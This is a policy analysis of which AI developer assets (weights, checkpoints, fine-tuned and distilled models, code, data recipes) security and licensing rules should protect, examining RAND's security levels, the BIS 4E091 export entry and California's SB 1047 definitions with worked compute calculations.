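# What an AI security mandate must protect: model weights, checkpoints, fine-tuned and distilled models, code and algorithmic secrets

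## What a frontier developer holds and what a security rule has to define

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of what could be stolen from such a company is stored in computer files, and some is knowledge held by its staff. Rival companies, criminals and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to want it. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have required, or tried to require, these companies to keep their technology secure. Nearly all of the state and international frameworks that the Washington think tank CSIS examined in *Toward a Federal Framework* require security measures, and CSIS gives the example of protecting model weights and systems against unauthorized access.

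Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are the obvious thing to guard, because anyone who has them and enough hardware can run and alter the model without the developer's help. Developers also produce other things worth protecting, such as code, algorithmic secrets and checkpoints before the weights are finished, and fine-tuned and distilled models afterward. A legal duty covers these only if its wording includes them.

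### One model from start to finish

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, notes that the leading companies publish little about how they build their models. Smaller open projects publish nearly everything, so they give the best view of what a developer holds.

To build a model, developers and hired data workers first collect text, images and audio, largely from the internet. They then filter the data, remove duplicates and put it into a format that a model can learn from. The result is a very large set of files, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief who copied it would save a lot of labour, though much of the raw material was already public.

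The data recipe, as distinct from the data itself, is the method for choosing, cleaning, generating and mixing that data. It can be very short. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model, fits the data mixtures into one table and the training settings into another. A few researchers typically work out a recipe, and an employee could leave with much of it memorized.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives some idea of how much a training recipe matters. The researchers added a training stage of 500 billion tokens, built to a documented recipe for coding agents, to one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. They then gave identical further training to that model and to a copy that had skipped the stage. The extra stage raised scores on three versions of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, by 3.8, 7.0 and 3.5 points. Because the copy had no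 such stage at all, these gains reflect the added data and computing as well as the know-how. Another finding is more directly relevant to secrecy. Tests that took little computing did not reliably predict an unfinished model's final score, so the team had to carry candidates through the later training to compare them, which someone who stole the recipe would not need to do.

A frontier developer also holds code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model family, lists released software for pretraining, turning text and images into tokens, post-training and evaluation. Many engineers need access to such code because they work in it every day. A thief who has the code but not the weights cannot run the developer's model, but could use the code to train another model more efficiently, given enough chips. Part of any such code base is already public. Apertus, for example, is trained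 with a modified copy of Megatron-LM, a library that Nvidia gives away.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from most of the data and becomes a base model. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the chips and others rent them, so a model can be trained on another company's premises.

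During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and usually other data as well. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a checkpoint format that also includes optimizer moments, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of its next adjustment. A thief who has these along with the weights can resume the run from that point. Under common settings, the finished weights of a model with a trillion parameters (learned numbers) take up about 2 terabytes, and a full training checkpoint takes up about 12.

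The Olmo-core software splits each checkpoint across many files and labels each piece with its place in the whole, so engineers can reload the checkpoint on a cluster with a different layout from the one that saved it. A thief who took all the files could do the same, but one who took a single file would have only part of the checkpoint. A rule that protects "the weights" leaves unclear whether it covers that part.

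Developers use checkpoints as they work on a model. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an intermediate training stage that ran for about seven days on 64 chips. The developers saved several checkpoints during that stage and used them both for testing and as starting points for later training. A copy taken in the middle of a run may be a bit worse than the final model, but it is still a model, and whoever holds it can continue training it.

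Post-training makes the base model useful. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Each step produces more files. The Instella team released checkpoints from six stages, and Apertus has a separate repository for every post-training stage. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes several chat versions of a small Tamil-language model, all derived from one base. The developers chose step 700 of one run for release and kept the others as a record of what they had tried. A large company also accumulates internal variants, and some may lack the public version's safety training. Researchers handle these variants constantly, often under less formal procedures than the release candidate.

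Nobody has settled where one training stage ends and the next begins. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" had no standard definition, although developers commonly used the word, and supplies its own. The scoring guidance quoted in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose, defines a stage as "each identifiable step that constitutes a substantive change to the model" and allows for developers naming and dividing the steps differently. This is harmless in a disclosure index, but a security duty that begins when "training is complete" would let the developer choose when the duty starts.

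The developer makes further versions from the chosen model. A derivative is a model made from another by copying, altering or further training its weights, though laws define the word in different ways. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and doesn't require the teacher's weights. One small project, Agaram, involved both. Its chat model is a derivative of its own base model, and was trained on generated data in which open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download), mostly Google's Gemma, wrote the assistant replies. Students are often much smaller than their teachers, so a thief can run them on cheaper machines.

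The last category is deployed copies. To serve customers, the developer loads the weights onto many machines, in its own data centres or a cloud provider's. It may also deploy a model internally for its own staff, before release or with no release planned. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it, which may include a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. The filter is separate software, so a thief who copies the weights from a server gets the model without it.

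### Counting compute

Whom a law covers often depends on how much computing went into training, measured in operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, applies to systems above that threshold, according to the summary in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

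A standard approximation gives the total for a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding another 4.

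Training a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13) reaches the threshold, because 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 is almost exactly 10^26 operations. A model half that size would need twice the tokens, about 33 trillion.

Many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, the parameter count in the formula should include only the active parameters. Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters in total but only 2.8 billion active for any one token, so a regulator who used the total would overstate its compute nearly sixfold. The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate training text, which can be considerable in reinforcement learning. Whether that compute counts depends on the wording of each law.

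The compute used to produce a late-stage file is a poor measure of its value. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model on a further billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the original run. Yet the fine-tuned copy retains nearly all the capability the original run produced.

### Who is covered and what is protected

Every security rule has to define both a coverage test, which determines the models or developers the rule applies to, and a protected asset, which a covered developer must keep secure. Drafters easily confuse the two because the term "frontier model" seems to define both.

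A security rule that covers only models above a compute threshold can leave a valuable distilled model unprotected. Suppose a law applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and requires it to secure the weights of "any model trained with more than 10^26 operations". A hypothetical company, Northgate, comes under the law by training a large model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It then distils that model into a student with 30 billion parameters, using 5 trillion tokens. By the formula, training the student took 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Northgate keeps the student on an ordinary office server, and an intruder copies it. The student does most of what customers wanted from the large model, but Northgate has not broken this law because the student is below the threshold.

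Northgate's checkpoints raise a similar problem. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function". Each checkpoint has different values, so on a literal reading each is a different model. If Northgate's law used that definition, a checkpoint saved four-fifths of the way through the run, at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, would be a model below the compute threshold.

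In both cases the law uses one number, training compute, to decide which companies it covers and what they must protect. Compute is a tolerable way to pick out companies, since few can afford a run of that size, but it is a poor measure of what is worth stealing, and drafters don't have to use it for that. The law could cover Northgate because of its largest run and then list separately what Northgate must guard. A coverage test based on compute can also miss a cloud company that holds a full copy of the large model's weights on its servers but has trained nothing.

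### Two ways a definition fails

A definition of the protected asset is too narrow if it leaves out something that gives a thief most of the value, as with Northgate's student. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, may be too narrow in this way. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the theft provision in its definition of "critical safety incident" covers "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of model weights". That wording does not cover the theft of training code or a data recipe. Whether the omission matters depends on how much of a frontier model's value a competent thief could rebuild from those things, an empirical question on which experts disagree.

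The other failure is a rule so broad that nobody can comply. By LegisLetter's account, S. 2938 would require developers to give the government, on request, their underlying code, training data, model weights, interface engines and detailed architecture information. That breadth makes sense for disclosure, since inspectors may need to see any of it. It would not work as a list of things to keep secure, because "training data" includes public web pages and "underlying code" includes libraries such as Megatron-LM that anyone can download. Developers also could not restrict the rest of their code as tightly as their weights and still expect engineers to get any work done. Companies would probably comply only on paper, and the regulator would have to choose which violations to pursue.

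Security specialists already treat these assets differently. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked what the field should work on. Hardware-based protection for weights, code and data in use came fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights alone came eighth. The ranking is a matter of opinion, and the paper discloses that several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services. But there is an engineering reason to give weights their own module. They are huge and seldom change once finished, so a company can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers. That monitoring would not catch a leak of a recipe short enough to fit in a table.

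### Security as a condition of a licence

A security licence condition is a security duty that a developer must meet to be allowed to train, hold or deploy a model. A developer that breaches the condition can lose that permission, whereas one that breaches an ordinary duty risks a fine. Defining the protected assets too broadly or too narrowly therefore has more serious consequences under a licence condition.

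No such licence for frontier developers is in force in the United States as of early December 2026. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models, and it expressly denied any authority for mandatory licensing. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as terms on which the government receives a model, and it sets no rule for how the developer must store its own copy.

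Ten days later the Commerce Department did impose a licence of a kind. It used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic shut off access for everyone. The measure governed who could receive the models, and the department withdrew it on June 30 in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026).

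Some critics think a licensing system exists anyway. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress points to the export controls and to OpenAI's decision, at the government's request, to delay the general launch of GPT-5.6 until officials approved it. The think tank opposes the administration on much else, but "voluntary" is a generous description of these events. Still, the system it describes is for approving releases. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains a security condition or what such a condition would protect.

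Actual licences exist only in bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4 that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Two rival bills, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models. The July version of FRONTIER applies the word "license" to the outside organisations that would check developers' work; developers would only have to register. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would apply earlier. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls for a pause on advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and model reviews in place. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as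 a permit to work on advanced AI.

The stage at which a developer needs a licence affects what the licence's security condition can protect. By the time a developer applies to release a model, the checkpoints, internal variants and training recipe have existed for months and could already have been stolen. A permit to train could impose security duties from the first day of the run. Either kind of licence has to define what the developer must secure, and the wording available to copy comes mostly from texts written for other purposes, such as reporting statutes and voluntary frameworks.

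## Finished weights as the protected asset, 2023 to May 2025

The first American texts on AI security mostly named model weights as the thing to protect. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), made the fullest argument for starting with the weights. According to the report, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

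RAND's first reason for singling out weights is that they combine everything expensive about a model. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model requires the computing power, the training data and the developer's algorithmic improvements. Someone who has stolen the weights needs only hardware to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

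The other reason is that weights are more practical to protect than architectures or training data. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers and engineers need to know it. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and few people who use a model need direct access to them. Users send inputs and receive outputs, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that makes copying difficult. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, which leaves the developer with little exclusive control to defend.

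This second reason concerns what a company can protect, and it would hold even if the code were as valuable to a thief as the weights. RAND left source code, architecture and training data outside the study but acknowledged that their confidentiality is crucial to overall security, so a drafter who cites the report as proof that only weights matter has misread it.

### Five attackers, five levels and five places

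RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing and bribery to military takeover. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
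|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, limited staff permissions, best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and off staff devices, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines for weights, access only through a restricted interface |
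| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that made the theft a priority.

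A licence could refer to one of these levels instead of listing measures, though RAND offered them to security teams for calibration and said explicitly that they were not a compliance regime. A level specifies only how well a company must protect its assets, so the licence still has to define which assets it covers.

RAND's list of places is more helpful for that purpose. It considered five environments in which weights need protection:

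- training
- research on trained large models, such as fine-tuning
- internal deployment, for the company's own use
- public deployment through an API (an interface that lets customers' software use the model)
- deployment on the premises of another organisation that runs the model itself

Read with this list, "weights" covers a training run in progress, the variants on a research cluster and the copy in a customer's building, as well as the finished file. That breadth matters because one of the 38 attacks is to find an additional, less secure copy. A law that used the word "weights" without the list would lose much of that breadth.

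The list does have a gap, because RAND's research environment focused on work with large trained models and left out research on smaller ones. Northgate, the hypothetical company from the previous section, kept its distilled 30-billion-parameter student model on an office server. If Northgate classed work on that model as small-model research, a rule based on RAND's environments might not cover it.

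### Executive order 14110

President Biden signed executive order 14110 on October 30, 2023, before RAND finished its report. The order (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

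Companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights of these models, along with "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". Separately, they had to describe the physical and digital safeguards that would "assure the integrity of that training process" against sophisticated attackers.

In security, integrity means that nobody has tampered with something, and confidentiality means that nobody unauthorised has seen or copied it. The training item covers only integrity. Copying a checkpoint does not disturb the training run, so a company could answer this item fully without explaining who was able to copy its checkpoints.

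The item on weights could fill the gap only for models that also met a compute test. The order defined a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs", which fits the numbers in a checkpoint as well as those in a finished model. But until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Northgate's student has enough parameters for the definition and might well have had the dangerous capabilities, but with 9 × 10^23 operations of general training, it would have fallen outside the reporting duties.

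This wording would have a more basic weakness as a licence condition, because it only requires a report. A company that left its weights on an unprotected server could comply by saying so. The wording could serve as the application form for a licence, with a minimum standard set elsewhere.

President Trump revoked the order through executive order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the June 2026 order on frontier models resemble those in the revoked one.

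### Licences proposed in the Senate

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley gave less attention to theft in the licensing framework they published in September 2023. It proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. To hold a licence, a developer would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions did not mention protecting weights or any other asset from theft. The framework dealt separately with the transfer of advanced models to rival countries, through export controls.

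Mitt Romney and three other senators came closer in April 2024. Under their framework, developers of frontier models would have followed cybersecurity standards to keep models from leaking early or being stolen, and would have needed a licence before release. The security duty would have started during development, which is an advantage over a condition that begins with the licence application. The framework protected "the model", a term that easily covers weights and arguably covers checkpoints, but is hard to apply to a data recipe. Both frameworks were outlines of a few pages, and a bill based on either would have needed definitions that the senators had not written.

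### Export item 4E091

Export control, which already worked through licences, produced the most exact definition from this period. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls. The rule added weights to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods, software and technology subject to those controls, under the classification number 4E091.

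BIS gave reasons much like RAND's. It argued that architectures and supporting code are often public, or are easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. A hostile country that obtained them could not use the model without the weights, or train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips. The same rule restricted exports of those chips, so the case for controlling weights but not architectures or code depended on the chip controls working. That case is much weaker against a thief who already has a large cluster.

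The entry covers "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". Parameters include any value learned during training. Exporters needed a licence to send them anywhere, and BIS would by default refuse one outside a group of close partners. An exception let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, receive weights without a licence if they met certain conditions. BIS did not restrict customers' use of a model through an API.

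The technical notes to the entry are the best drafting of the period. They cover fine-tuned models by counting pretraining and all later training together, so the entry doesn't need the word "derivative". A fine-tuned copy of Northgate's large model starts from the original 1.2 × 10^26 operations and stays on the list however few the fine-tuning added.

The notes also catch Northgate's student. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer must count the operations spent generating that data. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations that trained it. Northgate's student learned from the outputs of the company's own closed model, so its count is:

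9 × 10^23 (its own training) + 1.2 × 10^26 (the teacher's training) + the operations spent generating the data

The total exceeds 10^26, so the student is on the list. BIS required only that one teacher's outputs make up a tenth of the training. It counted a teacher's checkpoints and fine-tuned variants as a single model, so a developer could not avoid the rule by spreading the work among near-identical copies.

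The notes did less to protect checkpoints. Northgate's training run would cross 10^26 operations five-sixths of the way through. On a plain reading of the entry, a checkpoint saved after that point would be controlled, but any earlier one could be exported freely, even though one saved just before it would be nearly as good.

### A further-trained open-weight model

BIS left published weights off the list. No known open-weight model had reached 10^26 operations, and BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It cited a July 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. The report had found insufficient evidence to justify restricting open weights.

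BIS also had to decide how to treat models made by a company that downloads an open-weight model, trains it further and keeps the result private. Exempting all of them could let a developer start from public weights and do most of a frontier training run without controls, while exempting none could mean that ordinary fine-tuning of a very large open model required an export licence. BIS exempted these models unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The law firm Perkins Coie also read the rule as covering closed models derived from open ones once the additional training passed a limit.

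A hypothetical company, Harrow, downloads an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. It trains the model for another 3 × 10^25 operations and keeps the new weights private.

1. The total is 8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold for the entry.
2. A quarter of that total is 2.75 × 10^25. This is higher than 2.5 × 10^25, so it becomes the limit on additional training.
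3. Harrow added 3 × 10^25, which is over the limit. It needs a licence, or an exception, to export the weights.

If Harrow had added only 2.6 × 10^25 operations, whether it needed a licence would have depended on an ambiguity in the rule. The entry refers to 25 percent of the training operations "defined in Note 2". If that means all the training the new model has received, the limit is a quarter of 1.06 × 10^26, or 2.65 × 10^25, and Harrow is exempt. If it means only the training of the original open model, a quarter is 2 × 10^25, so the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25 applies instead and Harrow needs a licence. The first reading fits the wording better, because Technical Note 2 defines operations to include pretraining and everything after it. The second matches another part of the rule, which allowed certain data centres to fine-tune controlled models by up to 25 percent of the "original"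 model's operations. BIS's explanation of the entry added to the confusion by giving the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25.

Harrow could also get its model off the list by publishing the weights, since the exemption applied to any published model, or by waiting for someone else to publish a better one. The entry did not cover models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. This is sensible for export control, but a security licence that copied the rule would let a company stop guarding a model because someone had published a stronger one, even if the company's model had a specialised and dangerous ability that general benchmarks did not measure.

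The arithmetic also does not account for the purpose of the additional training. Harrow could use 10^24 operations to make the open model expert in cyberattacks, keep the result private and remain exempt. California's legislature faced a related question about fine-tuned copies when it wrote SB 1047 in 2024.

### Security conditions, and a slow withdrawal

Export controls normally govern where something goes, but the Diffusion Rule also set security conditions for data centres abroad, which makes it the closest thing to a security licence in this period. The rule's text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required approved data centres to store 4E091 weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. They had to work out how much data each interface needed to send for its legitimate purpose and prevent it from sending more. Any interface fast enough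 to leak the full weights within six months had to be a narrow, well-defined API, reviewed and secured against extraction. The exception for companies from partner countries depended on the same storage rules. These conditions resemble measures in RAND's third and fourth levels.

One condition required data centres to give the highest confidentiality rating to "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as well as to weights. BIS had made weights the item that needed a licence, then required the licence holder to secure a second asset too. A security law needs the same separation between its coverage test and the assets it protects. However, the clause did not explain which techniques counted, and a data centre that rented chips to a developer might not have known which of its customer's files contained them. The conditions also applied only to approved data centres and to weights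 held abroad under the exception, so a developer that kept its model in the United States and exported nothing had no duty under them.

None of these requirements ever became binding. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, companies did not have to comply until May 15. The storage conditions for weights would not have applied until January 15, 2026. On May 13, 2025, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reported.

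The announcement did not repeal the Diffusion Rule. GAO concluded on May 12, 2026 that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The formal repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirmed that nobody had ever enforced the rule. The repeal took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because 4E091 was never enforced during its 22 months in the regulations, there is no record of how its definitions would have worked in practice.

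### What older export categories reached

The Commerce Control List already had entries for software and technology when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights, but the computer entries that BIS reprinted with the Diffusion Rule mostly do not cover an AI developer's code and know-how.

Entry 4D090 covers software "specially designed" or modified for developing or producing computers that contain advanced AI chips. Entry 4D001 does the same for several older classes of computer and for some controlled software. A program that helps engineers design an AI server could fall under these entries. A program that trains a language model on that server does not fall under them, because its purpose is to produce a model.

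Know-how comes under 4E001, which covers technology for developing, producing or using controlled computers and software. Training a frontier model uses advanced computers, but the entry expressly excludes technology for the "use" of those listed for their advanced AI chips. It also doesn't cover know-how for producing weights, because it applies to technology for equipment (group 4A) and software (group 4D), and BIS put weights in group 4E, with technology. Under these entries, therefore, the know-how for making weights did not need a licence, although the finished weights did.

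Hacking tools are an exception. Entry 4E001 also covers technology for developing "intrusion software", so some of a developer's cybersecurity research might need a licence, whichever model it relates to.

### Large files and short ones

The focus on weights made engineering sense. To copy out the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model within six months, a thief would have to send about 127 kilobytes per second undetected. A company that keeps the weights on a few machines can limit how much data those machines send while still letting researchers use the model.

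Public deployment makes this harder. A popular service that generates a million tokens, or roughly 4 megabytes of text, every second could send out 2 terabytes in about six days. A speed limit alone would not stop a thief who could disguise weights as ordinary answers, which is presumably why BIS also required a narrow interface for fast connections. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. They also disagreed about staff access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

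The same defences barely protect a data recipe. A detailed one might fill 100 kilobytes, which would pass through the 127-kilobyte-per-second connection in less than a second. RAND's levels include general measures for networks, staff and assets other than weights, so a company that reached SL3 would also protect its code better. But the strongest measures, such as isolated storage and hardware limits on output, apply to the weights.

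Whether that is a serious gap depends on the thief. BIS was right that a recipe is of little use to a terrorist group without a data centre, but a rival state or company with thousands of chips could use one. BIS itself attributed closed models' lead over open ones partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances", which let their developers get more capability from the same computing power. Such a thief could use those advances in every model it trained afterward, whereas stolen weights would give it one model that would soon be out of date.

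## Fine-tuned copies in California's SB 1047, 2024

In 2024 California nearly enacted a security requirement that covered copies of a frontier model as well as the original. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required anyone training a very large model to protect it from theft, test it for catastrophic risks and be able to shut it down. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

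Legislators rewrote the bill's treatment of fine-tuned copies three times. Wiener meant the last rewrite, in August, to reassure people who build on open-weight models. Read literally, it also exempted large developers from having to secure most of the fine-tuned copies they made themselves.

### Derivatives start outside the duty

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on February 7, defined derivative models separately. A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or one likely to perform about as well. A derivative was any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model, or a combination of a model with other software. The definition excluded only models trained entirely independently.

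The security duty applied to covered models that were not derivatives. Before training one, the developer had to put protections in place against theft or escape of the weights, unless it could certify that the model would have no dangerous capabilities.

Wiener presumably left derivatives out to spare people who adapt someone else's model, but the definition didn't require a derivative to belong to someone else. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a June hearing, that a developer could train a model, put an unaltered copy on other machines and treat the copy as exempt. This is a serious flaw in a security duty, because it would have allowed the less secure extra copies that RAND warned about.

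Nobody seems to have pressed the point in the Senate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors. The opponents were the trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1.

### June: a limit on derivatives, then a duty to secure them

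Wiener amended the bill on June 5, after it reached the Assembly. The amended version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It no longer covered models that performed as well but fell below these thresholds.

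The same amendments narrowed the definition of a derivative. A fine-tuned model no longer counted as one if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the operations that went into the original. Without such a limit, a company that published its weights might have stayed responsible for a model that someone else had largely built. The EU later took a similarly proportional approach to modified models. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the 25 percent limit, having suggested a similar fix himself. He was much less happy about the $100 million test, which he blamed on industry lobbying and false claims about the bill.

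At its June 18 hearing, the privacy committee replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. The two limits are the same for the large model that Northgate, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because a quarter of that is 3 × 10^25. For bigger models, the fixed limit is lower. Under the June 5 rule, someone fine-tuning a model trained with 10^27 operations could have used 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the new limit, before the result stopped being a derivative.

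More importantly for security, the committee also closed the copy-and-paste loophole. It rewrote the bill to refer to "covered models and covered model derivatives" and made developers responsible for both. It removed the exemption for developers who certified their own models as harmless.

The security duty now extended to derivatives "controlled by the developer", and the same limit applied to the shutdown requirement. The limit addressed a complaint from the open-source community. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the bill could make developers liable for downstream uses they did not control. Under the committee's text, a company that published its weights did not have to guard or shut down the copies on other people's computers.

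The committee doubted its own figure of 3 × 10^25. The original developer remained responsible for a copy fine-tuned with less compute than that, and the committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much extra training. It cited leaked specifications, which it admitted might be unreliable, indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Yet OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training. The committee responded by letting a new state body revise the compute thresholds from 2027.

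Its definition of a derivative had no dollar amount and, judging by two law firms' accounts, neither did the definition in the July version of the bill. Foley & Lardner (2024) described derivatives as including copies fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. Orrick (2024) reported that fine-tuning a covered model with at least that many operations produced another covered model. Under the July version, every fine-tuned copy that Northgate held was either a derivative or a covered model, and Northgate had to secure all of them.

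### August: the $10 million floor

The $10 million floor was part of a package of amendments that the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved on August 15, by 11 votes to 3. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the co-sponsors, called it a "permanent fine-tuning threshold". He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spends less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune an existing covered model "is not considered a 'developer'" and has no obligations. The Assembly amended the bill on August 19 and again on August 22, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The August 22 text, which the California Legislature published for comparison with the final one, already contains the floor.

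Calvin said the package came out of talks with industry, academics and the open-source community, and he described the floor as protection for open-source developers. Anthropic had asked for many of the other changes. Fortune (2024) reported that the company became more supportive of the bill after Wiener adopted several of its suggestions, but did not link Anthropic to the floor.

Calvin described the floor as a test of who counts as a developer, and it did serve as one through the definition of a covered model. The drafters also put it in the definition of a derivative, which determined what a developer had to secure.

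### The final text

The enrolled bill, the version that the California Legislature sent to the governor, defined a covered model as either of two things until 2027:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million

A "covered model derivative" was any of four things:

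1. an unmodified copy of a covered model
2. a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning"
3. a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding three times 10^25" operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million
4. a copy "combined with other software"

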